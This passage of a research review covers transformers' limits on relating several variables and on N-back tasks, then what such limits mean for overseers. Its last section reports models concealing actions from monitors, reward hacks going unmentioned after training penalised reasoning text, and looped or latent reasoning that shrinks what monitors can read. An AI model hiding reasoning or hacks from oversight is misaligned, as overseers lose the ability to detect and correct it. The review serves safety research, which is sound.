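This score is 1 if x + y is a multiple of M and lower otherwise. In the example, the 3 scores 1 with the 17, 0 with the 12 and −0.81 with the 5. Multiplying every score by a large constant gives nearly all the weight to the matches. A blank token, which scores as highly as a match but has a value of zero, takes the weight when there is no match. The head's output is therefore close to zero when there is no match and at least about one half when there is. The queries and keys need only three numbers each, however long the list is.

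This method fails on Match3. The 3 is useful to the 5 only if the 12 is also in the list, but the score for the 5 and the 3 is the same either way.

### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford and colleagues proved that, for long enough lists and M of at least N + 1, no single layer can solve Match3 if

m × p × H ≤ cN / log log N

Here N is the length of the list, m is how many numbers each query, key and value contains, p is the number of bits per number, H is the number of heads, and c is a fixed positive constant. The proof assumes the layer can do unlimited processing on each token separately, before and after attention, so the bottleneck is the exchange of information between tokens. Because log log N grows very slowly, the layer has to grow almost in proportion to the list. Going from 1,000 numbers to a million raises the bound more than 700-fold.

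The proof turns the layer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice and Bob each have n bits and want to know whether there is any place where both have a 1. In 1979 Andrew Yao proved that any procedure without randomness requires them to exchange at least n bits in the worst case. An attention layer that solved Match3 would let them do it with fewer:

1. Alice and Bob turn their bits into a list that opens with a 1. Suppose n is 3 and M is 20. For a 1 in the first, second or third place, Alice writes 2, 3 or 4 and Bob writes 17, 16 or 15. Both write 1 for a zero. If Alice has 101 and Bob has 011, the list is 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 16, 15. The opening 1 has a match (1 + 4 + 15 = 20) because both have a 1 in the third place.
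2. Both know how the layer works, so each can compute the scores between the opening 1 and their own half of the list.
3. For each head, Alice sends Bob the total of her raw weights. Bob adds his own and sends back the overall total.
4. Alice can now work out how much her half contributes to each head's average. She sends Bob the result, which is m numbers per head.
5. Bob adds the contribution from his half and finishes the calculation. The layer's answer for the opening 1 tells him whether they share a 1.

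This takes roughly m × p × H × log log N bits. If that were less than n, about half the length of the list, Alice and Bob would have used fewer bits than Yao's minimum, so no such layer can exist. This argument does not apply to Match2, because Alice and Bob could each look for a partner in their own half and exchange a single bit.

Sanford and colleagues' version of the list starts with a 0, which always has a match under their definition because 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) avoids this mistake by excluding zeros and starting the list with a 1. It reaches a similar bound for one layer.

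The bound does not always constrain real models. For example, the proof does not rule out a single layer of the largest GPT-3 model solving Match3 on the longest input it accepts. Sanford and colleagues mention that this model accepted 2,048 tokens and had an m of 128. With 16-bit numbers, even one head can pass on 128 × 16 = 2,048 bits, about twice what Alice and Bob need for a list that long.

### What more layers might change

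Two small layers can solve the lists that the proof uses. The first number is always the same, so the task is to find a pair that adds up to 19. The first layer can mark every number that has such a partner, and the second can check whether any number is marked.

For Match3 in general, Sanford and colleagues conjecture that several layers are not enough either, unless the model's size grows as some power of N. They argue informally that if one matching triple is hidden among random numbers, nothing indicates where to look until two of the three are brought together, and each layer can bring together only a limited amount of information. This suggests that m × p × H × D, where D is the number of layers, has to be at least around √N. For a million numbers that is only about 1,000, which one GPT-3 head already exceeds. Their method for solving Match3 with standard attention checks the pairs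 in batches and needs m × D to be around N². The gap between √N and N² is so wide that the conjecture, even if true, is little help in predicting when a particular model will fail.

### Adding triples to attention

Third-order attention gives each token a score for every pair of other tokens. The 3 and the 12 can get a single score for the 5, computed from the cosine of the sum of all three numbers. Sanford and colleagues showed that one such head solves Match3 with only five numbers in each query and key. But an input of 1,000 tokens needs a billion scores per head, compared with a million in ordinary attention.

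Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations*, tested three designs on detecting whether any three numbers in a list of 16 matched, with M set to 64. One design used standard attention and another used third-order attention. The third used triangle multiplication, an operation from programs that predict protein shapes. It stores information about every pair of positions, and updates each pair using the stored information that links its two positions to every third position. The computation this requires grows with the cube of the input length, as it does for third-order attention.

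All three designs did badly with very little training data. With more data and more layers, standard attention consistently did worse than the other two, and triangle multiplication did best in models with few layers. These models had only about 1,000 parameters each. The test may also have been easier than it looks. A random list of 16 numbers contains 560 triples, of which about nine should match, so lists with no match are rare and may have telltale features, such as containing only odd numbers, which makes a match impossible.

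Amiraslani and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Attention*, kept standard attention and added a second pathway for triples, with a small network to combine the two. They call this design HOMA. They tested it on Match3 with a single layer and even shorter lists. Width here is the size of the list of numbers that represents each token:

| Design | 6 numbers, width 32 | 6 numbers, width 64 | 8 numbers, width 64 | 8 numbers, width 128 |
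|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 83.5% | 83.0% | 76.1% | 73.1% |
| Triples only | 92.1% | 95.8% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Both (HOMA) | 96.7% | 99.3% | 85.3% | 92.5% |

Every design solved Match2 almost perfectly, so the pairs-only models could handle the arithmetic. Making them wider did not help. The lower bound cannot explain their failure, because six numbers below 30 fit into 30 bits and even the narrower models could pass on far more. Amiraslani and Gao had removed the usual step that processes each token after attention, and the proof allows that step unlimited computing power. Their results therefore concern what a layer without it learns in practice.

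HOMA needed 60% more parameters than standard attention at width 32 and 19% more at width 128. It also uses more memory at the same width. To keep long inputs manageable, it restricts triples to a short window, and a triples-only version performed no better than chance when the relevant tokens lay outside that window. On real protein data, pairs-only models needed up to 52 times as many parameters to match HOMA at predicting local structure, but the designs differed much less at predicting how brightly mutated proteins glow. *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026) proposes an approximation that may reduce the computation triple attention requires, so that it grows with the square of the input length, as in standard attention.

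### Match3 in large language models

In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families on a version of Match3 that covers only the last number in the list. They suspected that trained models can accurately pass only a small, fixed amount of information from one part of the input to another, even if their design allows more. Under this assumption, Match2 stays easy at any length because the model only has to fetch one number, but Match3 gets harder as the list grows, even when their mathematical model has more rounds of attention.

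The results fitted this prediction. Most models did consistently well on tasks that need little information to pass between parts of the input, though Match2 was the hardest of these. On Match3, even the large models did no better than guessing once the list had 200 numbers.

The same thing happened when the models had to determine whether a string of bits had more ones than zeros. That task involves no triples, but it requires information from the whole input. The failures on Match3 are therefore weak evidence of a specific problem with three-way relations.

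Written reasoning largely removes the difficulty by turning Match3 into a series of Match2 problems. To check the 5 in the example, a model can write that the 3 would need a 12 and then look for one. If there were none, it could go on to the 8. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method is about as short as possible for a model that can pass on only a fixed amount of information at each step, because the number of tokens it writes has to grow in proportion to the length of the list.

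They also tested GPT-5.2 on lists of 5 to 101 numbers. With reasoning off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance as the lists got longer. With reasoning on, even at the low setting, it was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in line with the length of the list. When they turned off its hidden reasoning and asked it to think step by step in its answer, it often looked for the missing partner without being told to. With a limit of 50 or 100 words, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy, but with 200 words it was nearly perfect on 101 numbers.

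### When the question names the variables

Checking whether 3, 5 and 12 add up to a multiple of 20 also involves three numbers, but it requires no search. Attention can collect the three numbers in one place, and later processing can combine them.

Sanford and colleagues have a separate result that fits this case better. In their sparse averaging task, each token lists q positions, and the model has to average the values stored there. One head can do this if m is roughly proportional to q, with an extra factor of log N, and cannot if m × p is much smaller than q. The required m therefore depends mainly on the number of items the model has to collect, and hardly at all on the input length. It roughly doubles when the number of items goes from three to six, with no special threshold at four.

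One of Amiraslani and Gao's experiments seems to show a limit at about that number. Their models had to determine whether an odd number of bits in certain fixed positions were ones, which depends on every bit. A pairs-only model with one layer learned this perfectly for three bits, but accuracy fell sharply with four and five. With five bits, even 12 layers were not enough within the training allowed. The same models could determine whether most of the bits were ones, so they had access to all of them. This resembles the human limit, but these models again lacked the usual processing after attention, and they had only 3,000 training sequences. A layer with that processing could in principle collect the five bits and compute the answer.

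The position of the variables in the text also matters. Sanford and colleagues showed that Match3 becomes easy if the two partners are always next to each other, because one layer can add neighbouring numbers and the next can solve Match2 on the sums. The details of a fact are also close together in ordinary sentences such as "John played soccer at the school on Monday", so early layers could merge these four details into a single representation. A later layer would then only have to compare two things, the fact and the question, however many details the fact contains.

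The Match3 bound therefore does not explain why models fail on REL's matrix puzzles, where the rule determines which numbers to combine, or on recall tests, where one look-up is enough. A tester can find out whether search is the problem by asking whether 3, 5 and 12 add up to a multiple of 20, and then whether any two numbers in the same list can be added to the 5 to make one. Both questions involve a relation among three numbers, so failing only the second, which requires a search, is not evidence of a limit on how many variables a model can relate.

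## Finding where inside the model the answer is lost

A model that gets a question wrong may have failed to find the right items in its input, or it may have found them and used them badly. Its answers alone don't show which happened, so researchers have looked inside models, mostly using the N-back task. They examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer, and change some of them to see how the answer changes.

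### Two explanations for the same error

Suppose a model doing 2-back reads R, K, T, R. It should compare the last R with K and answer "no match", but the first R, three places back, is a lure.

If the model answers "match", its attention may have gone to the wrong place. On the precision account, a model that cannot sharply distinguish neighbouring positions gives some of the attention meant for the K to the R beside it. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, based this account on small models that they trained only on N-back. Their main design had one layer with one attention head and no processing after attention. As N increased, accuracy fell and attention spread over more letters. Accuracy was also higher at positions where more attention went to the right letter, but both rose during training, so this correlation doesn't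 show that one caused the other. Most versions with a second layer or more heads were over 95% accurate. Gong and Zhang cautioned against comparing their models directly with large language models.

In the interference account, attention reaches the K, but information about the other letters gets mixed in before the model answers. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) found that a two-layer model could learn the task perfectly, while a range of pretrained language models had trouble with it. The pretrained models held several letters in overlapping representations, and suppressing information about the letters improved their performance.

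Some attention figures from Hu and Lewis fit the precision account poorly. One head in Qwen2 72B gave the right letter an average of 72% of its attention over a sequence, while no head in Llama 3.1 70B gave it more than 9%. Yet Llama named the right letter more often than Qwen on 2-back.

### Where attention goes when the model is wrong

Averages like these include all the correct answers. Attention could usually reach the right letter and miss it only when the model makes a mistake. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, therefore looked at the errors separately. (This is the same Gong who co-wrote the precision paper and led the study that put ChatGPT's capacity at three.)

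The 15 models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Each read three solved examples and then a new sequence with four lures. The prompt always showed the correct answers to earlier letters, so a model's own mistakes could not lead it to do a different task. Median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, the typical model answered "match" to 79% of lures that were one place off, but to only 4% of other non-matches. Another lag fitted the answers better than the correct one in 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at 4-back or above.

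To find the heads that matter, Gong used activation patching, which copies part of a model's activations from one run into another. Suppose the input is R, T, R in one run, so the 2-back answer is "match", and K, T, R in another, so it is "no match". If copying a single head's output from the first run into the second pushes the answer towards "match", that head carries information needed for the task. One head usually stood out. At 2-back it accounted for 16% to 73% of the difference between the runs, depending on the model.

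Gong then measured where the five most important heads attended when a model missed a match. Attention counted as on target if the target's line received at least as much as each adjacent line. It was off target on a median of only 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. On 41–57% of misses, attention was on target but the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer. On another 27–43%, the output pointed to the right answer, which the model lost in later layers.

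This is weaker evidence against the precision account than it seems. The heads were on target for about 90% of the matches that models got right, but for only about 25% of the non-matches they got right. The heads seem to search for an earlier copy of the current letter. On a match, that copy is at the target by definition, so a head can find it without distinguishing two places back from three. The measure also covers only the target's line and its neighbours, so a head could count as on target while most of its attention is elsewhere.

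The medians also hide an important exception in Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, whose attention was off target on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five heads may not represent what Qwen2.5-14B was doing as a whole. Even so, the finding that attention usually reaches the target does not hold for the model closest in size to those people use.

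When models fell for a lure, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target in 91–96% of cases, and that line was typically the lure's. The precision account predicts this. Gong replies that a head searching for the current letter will naturally attend to the lure, and that the mistake is treating the lure as a match. Avoiding that mistake requires information about how far back the letter was.

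### Information the model has but barely uses

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activations. Gong trained probes to tell matches from lures. In both, the current letter also appeared earlier, and only the distance back to that earlier letter differs. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random match above a random lure, so guessing gives 50%.

When trials were ranked by how strongly the models favoured "match", the median score was 63% at 2-back and 58% at 3-back. Probes trained on the same models' activations scored almost 100% at 2-back and 98% at 3-back at the best layer. Even among the lures that a model had wrongly called matches, the typical probe correctly identified 95% at 2-back and 86% at 3-back. The probes did no better than chance on the current letter's initial representation, so the models' layers must have computed the distance.

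The result varies by model family. On the lures that the four GPT-2 models got wrong at 3-back, the probes were right only 53–69% of the time, which suggests that much of the information may have been missing from the activations. A probe can also succeed by reading information that the model never uses, so researchers have to change the activations to find out what affects the answer.

### Sharpening attention and blurring the other letters

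If attention is too spread out, concentrating it should help. Gong did this by multiplying the attention scores of the three most important heads by about 1.5. If three letters had 60%, 30% and 10% of a head's attention, their shares would become about 70%, 25% and 5%.

If the other letters are interfering, making them harder to identify should help instead. Gong averaged the activations for each of the 20 letters in the task to find the part of them that represents which letter is present. For each answer, Gong then removed half of that part from every earlier letter except the target, at every layer. The model could still locate the other letters but had more difficulty identifying them.

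The table gives the median change in d′, mostly across 2-back, 3-back and 4-back. Replacing a head's output with its average, a form of ablation, removes what the head contributes on a particular trial.

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the same heads (2- and 3-back only) | −0.32 |
| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |
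| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Remove half of the other letters' content | +0.60 |
| Remove all of the other letters' content | +0.46 |
| Remove a random part of the activations, with as many dimensions | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's content instead (2- and 3-back only) | −1.54 |

Blurring the other letters raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and level. The random control shows that the gain did not come from disturbing the activations in general. When Gong tried the narrower method used by Xiong and colleagues, which removes a single direction from the activations, d′ rose by only 0.11.

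Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. At 2-back and 3-back, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate rose only from 81% to 83%. Those rates correspond to a rise in d′ from about 1.6 to 2.3.

A simple formula helps explain why blurring works so much better than sharpening:

d′ = (S + (1 − α)B) / √((1 − α)²D + Z)

S is the separation between matches and non-matches that the model would have without interference. B is the bias from the other letters, which is negative because lures push non-matches towards "match". D is the random variation those letters add, and Z is all other variation. α is the share of the other letters' content that the experiment removes. Suppose S is 3, B is −1, and D and Z are both 1. Then d′ is 1.41 with nothing removed and 2.24 with half removed. If the three sharpened heads contributed only a tenth of the competing content, removing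 all of their share would raise d′ only to 1.56. The formula also predicts that d′ is highest, at 3.00, when everything is removed, but in the experiment complete removal worked less well than removing half.

Blurring is useful as a causal test but not as a remedy, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the target to leave it unblurred, and identifying the target is part of the model's task.

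This also limits what the test can prove. Keeping only one letter sharp in effect marks it for the model, which would help whether or not the model confused neighbouring positions. Sharpening has a different weakness, because when a head gives its highest score to a lure, sharpening gives the lure even more weight. The tiny gain from sharpening therefore shows that attention is not too diffuse, but not that it goes to the right letter. The probes provide the best evidence that models can tell the positions apart. Together, the results make a good case that most of these models work out where the matching letter was but largely fail to use that information. It is less clear for lures than for misses whether that failure happens when attention selects a letter or afterwards.

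Blurring helped the larger models more. At 3-back, it raised the d′ of Qwen2.5-14B from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the 2.42 the model reached at 2-back without blurring. Removing the ten most important attention heads did less damage in larger models. It lowered the d′ of Qwen2.5-14B by only 0.21, while the smallest Pythia models lost about 1.6.

### Why a single layer behaves differently

Gong also trained 300 one-layer models like those behind the precision account. Their d′ fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back. Unlike deeper models, these cannot compare two letters after attention has retrieved them. Attention produces a weighted average, and the decision adds up a contribution from each letter.

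Suppose the only letters are R and T. Let a(R) and a(T) be what each contributes as the current letter, and b(R) and b(T) what each contributes as the target. If the attention weights are fixed, the possible totals are:

| Current letter | Target | Correct answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | Match | a(R) + b(R) |
| T | T | Match | a(T) + b(T) |
| R | T | No match | a(R) + b(T) |
| T | R | No match | a(T) + b(R) |

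Whatever the contributions are, the two matches add up to the same amount as the two non-matches, so matches cannot score higher on average. When Gong fixed the attention of trained one-layer models on exactly the two letters they needed to compare, d′ dropped to almost zero.

A one-layer model therefore has to compare the letters through the attention weights themselves, by giving the target more or less weight when it matches the current letter. Every other letter competes for that weight. Even here, the precision account is only partly right. Changing attention to reduce this competition flattened the decline. But the models whose attention most strongly favoured the right distance over neighbouring ones were no better at the task or at rejecting lures, and sharpening their attention made them worse at every level from 1-back to 5-back.

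A second layer solves the problem because the first layer can copy the target letter to the current position and the second can compare the two letters there. Two-layer models with a suitable way of representing position had a d′ of at least 4.5 at every level, with no steady decline. The language models in the study had between 6 and 48 layers, so their design does not force them to fail at 3-back. Comparing a word with the one exactly three places earlier rarely helps predict ordinary text, which may be why the models had not learned to do it well.

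### How models represent relations with three to six roles

N-back requires comparing only two letters at a time. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* is more relevant to how many variables a model can relate, because it examines activations in Llama 3.1 models for relations with three to six roles.

The study treats each token's activations as an arrow and measures how the arrows for one relation are arranged. The turn from one arrow to another is either clockwise or anticlockwise, and a set of three arrows is either left-handed or right-handed. This orientation can be calculated as a plus or minus sign, including for larger groups. If true groups of tokens usually share a sign and scrambled groups do not, the model represents the tokens of a relation in a characteristic arrangement.

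The measure of disagreement is entropy. It is 1 when plus and minus are equally common, about 0.47 when 90% of the signs agree, and 0 when all of them do. The table shows how much lower the entropy was for true groups than for scrambled ones, using the layer with the clearest result in each case:

| Roles | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
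| 4 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The difference was also larger when a group had as many tokens as the relation has roles than when it had fewer. It remained when the layers were chosen using half of the prompts and tested on the other half.

This pattern persists at five and six roles, although it should weaken or disappear there if models could not represent more than four. But a strong pattern doesn't mean that a model can use the relation, since the smallest model had the strongest pattern at every number of roles. The order and closeness of the tokens might also explain part of the difference, because the tokens of a true relation appear in the same statement. The figures do not measure capacity, and there is no stated value below which a model fails to reason correctly.

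The second half of the study tests whether changing the model's activations can change its answer. Each prompt contains an 8×8 grid of YES and NO markers. In one version, row 1 has a YES in column 1, row 2 has one in column 2, and so on. In another, several rows have a YES in the same column. The model has to choose the right description of the grid.

In the experiment, the model was given the grid with shared columns, but its activations at the YES and NO markers were moved towards those from the other version. This switched the answer almost completely in the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models. Moving only the average of the activations recovered less than 1% of the difference between the two answers, and adding random noise of the same size recovered about 2%. Shuffling the right activations among the markers recovered 14% in the 70-billion model and 9% in the 405-billion model.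 The answer therefore depends on how the activations are arranged across the markers, not just on which activations are present.

That is less surprising than it sounds, because changing the activations at an early layer is close to swapping one grid for the other before the model has processed it much. Shuffling the activations is similarly close to supplying a third grid. The study used only 32 prompts, and the target grid always had the same pattern.

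The steering results also don't cover relations with more than two roles, because each marker links one row to one column, which makes the grid a collection of binary relations. The 8-billion-parameter model chose the right description only 25% of the time, despite its strong results in the table above. A study of capacity would need to vary the number of roles in questions the model has to answer, then check whether the arrangement breaks down at the same number of roles as the model's answers start to fail.

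### Larger models and questions with several variables

Locating an item can be the weak step in other tasks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used patching to find out how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters retrieve items from lists. In their example, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. In another run, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Copying activations from the second run into the first can produce three different wrong answers:

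- **Jam**, if the activations carry Ann's position, because she is second in the other list and jam is second in this one.
- **Ale**, if they carry her name, because Ann loves ale in this list.
- **Pie**, if they carry a direct pointer to the answer from the other run.

The models used all three methods. In the middle of long lists, the signal for position spread over neighbouring entries, much as the precision account predicts, and the models relied more on the other two. A list of names allows these alternatives, but in N-back the position defines the right letter, so the model cannot use the letter's name instead.

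It is also unclear how limited newer models are. In de Langis and colleagues' tests, all six models became less accurate from 1-back to 3-back, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters. But in Wang and colleagues' study, two versions of Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than the largest model Gong tested, were almost perfect over the same levels. Either newer training has taught such models to use information that older ones did not use, or their accuracy now starts to fall at higher loads. Repeating the probes and interventions on Qwen3-8B would help show which explanation is right.

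Evidence about the strongest models is only behavioural. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models repeated digits in order almost perfectly but did very badly at reversing them. Interference is one possible reason, and it motivated the choice of task. The models may also have lost their place in the list or lacked practice at reversing. Deciding between these explanations requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not generally give outsiders for their best commercial models.

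The step from matching letters to reasoning is even larger. Hu and Lewis cite a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues that used questions such as "Who was the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The model identified the performer as John Lennon in its early layers, but often failed to get from Lennon to Yoko Ono in later ones. In such cases the model may have the right intermediate result too late to use it, which is a different problem from interference by similar items.

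The same methods could still help explain failures on questions with several variables. Suppose John played soccer at the school on Tuesday, and a model wrongly answers that he played there on Monday. A probe could test whether the model's activations record that the day is wrong. If they do, the model has the information but isn't using it, as with many lures. If they don't, the model may never have compared the days.

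A probe for the whole answer would be harder to interpret, because the probe itself might combine the details. If the activations recorded separately whether the person, game, place and day matched, a simple classifier could count the matches and answer "yes" only when there were four. The classifier would be right even if the model had never related the details. Researchers would therefore also need to blur the near matches, as Gong did with letters, in questions about two, three and four details. If accuracy still fell as details were added, interference from the near matches would not fully explain the decline.

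## What a measured limit tells an overseer

Overseers of AI models can rarely look inside them this way, so they rely mostly on what the models write and do. A measured limit could help them judge when a model's written reasoning is worth reading, how many rules a model can keep track of, and which decisions are too complicated for a reviewer to check. All three uses depend on assumptions that capacity tests do not verify.

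### When the text has to carry the work

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring can work. Models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to, though training could change this. There are also some tasks that a model can't solve without writing down its reasoning.

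In the standard design, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To continue working from a result in the last layer, the model has to write a token, which the next pass reads from the first layer. A chain of steps that is too long to finish in one pass through the layers must therefore go through the text at some point. If the model uses words in roughly their ordinary sense, as it learned to do from human writing, a reader can follow that part of the reasoning.

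Testing a model with and without written reasoning can show where the argument applies. On the short lists of point changes, writing out steps more than doubled the accuracy of the models that followed instructions. More than half of their correct answers with steps were therefore to questions they had got wrong without steps. They may not have needed the steps for the rest. The gain doesn't prove that the content of the steps mattered, since some models do slightly better when the prompt contains meaningless filler. Korbak and colleagues mention a more direct test, which is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

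The argument also implies only that some of the reasoning is in the text. The part that would reveal a harmful aim may be simple enough that the model never has to write it down. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage that requires planning ahead and avoiding detection, probably require extended reasoning, but they treat this as an open question.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has evidence both for the argument and for its limits. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor model answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it generally did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing. OpenAI concluded that Astra seemed to have less tendency and less need to write out its reasoning. The gap mostly closed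 when Astra wrote more, but it remained on a few tests.

OpenAI also told Astra to conceal what it was doing, and Astra sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, which fits the necessity argument. The protection therefore seems to hold for tasks that require written reasoning, but there will be fewer such tasks as models learn to do more without writing their reasoning out.

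### Why one capacity says little about another

An overseer wants to know whether a model could carry out a particular harmful task without writing anything down. A limit on a simpler task is weak evidence about this. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 identical letters but follow a chain of almost 300 instructions.

The recall task with names and obligations comes from *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), which warns that a model could get every answer right by looking up values, without being able to update a fact or act on it. The paper also cites mixed evidence on whether such tests are relevant to practical work. Training on artificial look-up tasks improved some models' answers to questions about several documents, but in another study, scores for finding a fact hidden in a long text did not reliably predict performance on other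 tasks with long inputs.

Mistakenly low scores are especially dangerous because an overseer may find them reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on the points questions only because of the answer format. An overseer who concluded that it could not add without writing would trust its written reasoning too much. Before relying on a low score, the overseer should check that the model understood the task, and ideally train it on the task.

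### What happens when training penalises the text

Written reasoning can become less informative if training penalises a model for what it writes. Google found this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The results concern reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

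During training, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from only one pair of runs.

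If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. On this estimate, the model still acknowledged most of its hacks but used far fewer words about them. Counting those words would have suggested that hacking was disappearing when it was becoming more common. The necessity argument offers little protection in such cases, because a model may be able to take a shortcut without writing about it.

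### Moving the work out of the text

Changes to a model's design can also let it do more work between written tokens. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before producing each token. A model with latent reasoning feeds its internal activations back in as its next input instead of a token, so it can take many steps without writing anything a monitor could read.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed a measure of how much room a design leaves for this. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the number of simple operations, each on at most two numbers, along the longest path through the model's computation from one readable point to the next. Operations that can happen at the same time do not add to the depth. Adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of two, because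 the first two can happen at the same time.

The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 model has a calculated depth of at most 4,490, and the 27-billion-parameter version has one of at most 11,662. These are upper bounds because a shallower network might compute the same thing. Doubling the input length adds only 8 to the smaller version's depth.

Redwood Research uses slightly different operations, so its figures are not directly comparable. For a standard model, it gives this approximation:

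depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ input length + 17)

Width is again the length of each token's list of numbers, and both logarithms are rounded up. An imaginary model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. The table shows how this changes with the design:

| How the model works | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 5,160 |
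| Writes 1,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning | 5,160 |
| Runs all its layers twice for each token | 10,320 |
| Takes 1,000 latent steps | 5,160,000 |

Looping is therefore a matter of degree. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as an ordinary model with 120 layers. Redwood Research found no open model with ordinary written reasoning and a depth above 17,000, so a long stretch of latent reasoning would be a much larger change.

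Developers can calculate the depth before they train a model, but they can't use it to predict whether anyone will be able to read the model's reasoning. Redwood Research counts tokens as readable if the model learned them from material people can understand and has not been modified to use them as a code for something else. Under this definition, text that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable.

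The depth is also a poor guide to how many variables a model can relate. The five-way interaction with 32 bars takes 31 subtractions, but 16 of them can happen at once, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, for a total of five rounds. Even if each round takes a model many operations, a depth in the thousands may be more than enough. The necessity argument is therefore much stronger for long chains of steps, such as following hundreds of swaps, than for a relation between five variables. A model that fails at five variables without writing may not have learned the method, and a later model of the same depth might succeed without writing.

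Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether more loops make the text less revealing. They gave two small models questions with the correct answer included as a user's guess, and a monitor checked whether the reasoning acknowledged using it. Their score compares how often the monitor noticed this with how often the guess must have made the difference. These are the smaller model's scores when it had instructions not to reveal the guess's influence:

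| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Five other tasks, three of which used an extra condition in place of a guess, showed no such consistent decline. Changes in accuracy did not explain the pattern. The looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. More loops can therefore make reasoning less revealing, but the evidence comes from only some tasks and one family of small models.

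The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had used looping in part of its Astra model. Several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a statement quoted by Redwood Research that the depth of the company's current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

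That rules out anything like a thousandfold increase, but Redwood Research considers even a doubling equal to years of ordinary growth in depth. It is unclear how much looping contributed to the decline in what monitors could learn from Astra's reasoning, since a more capable model may also need to write less.

### Ten rules at 95% each

A model that has to obey or enforce a set of rules may forget some of them. If it recalls each of ten rules 95% of the time, how often it recalls all ten depends on whether the errors happen together.

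In the worst case, the model never forgets two rules at once. Each rule is then missing in a different 5% of cases, so at least one is missing in 50% of them. In the best case, the model forgets all ten rules on the same occasions and recalls everything the other 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it recalls all ten 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. Ravulapalli and Chadha give the general formulas, which produce these figures for other numbers of rules:

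| Rules, each recalled 95% of the time | All recalled, worst case | All recalled, independent errors | All recalled, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 50 | 0% | 8% | 95% |

If a model recalls each of the ten rules 99.5% of the time, it will recall all ten at least 95% of the time, regardless of how the errors are correlated.

An average can hide a serious weakness. If a model always recalls nine of ten rules but recalls the tenth only half the time, its average recall is 95%, but it recalls all ten 50% of the time. Overseers should test every rule, especially since recall can depend on a rule's position in the list.

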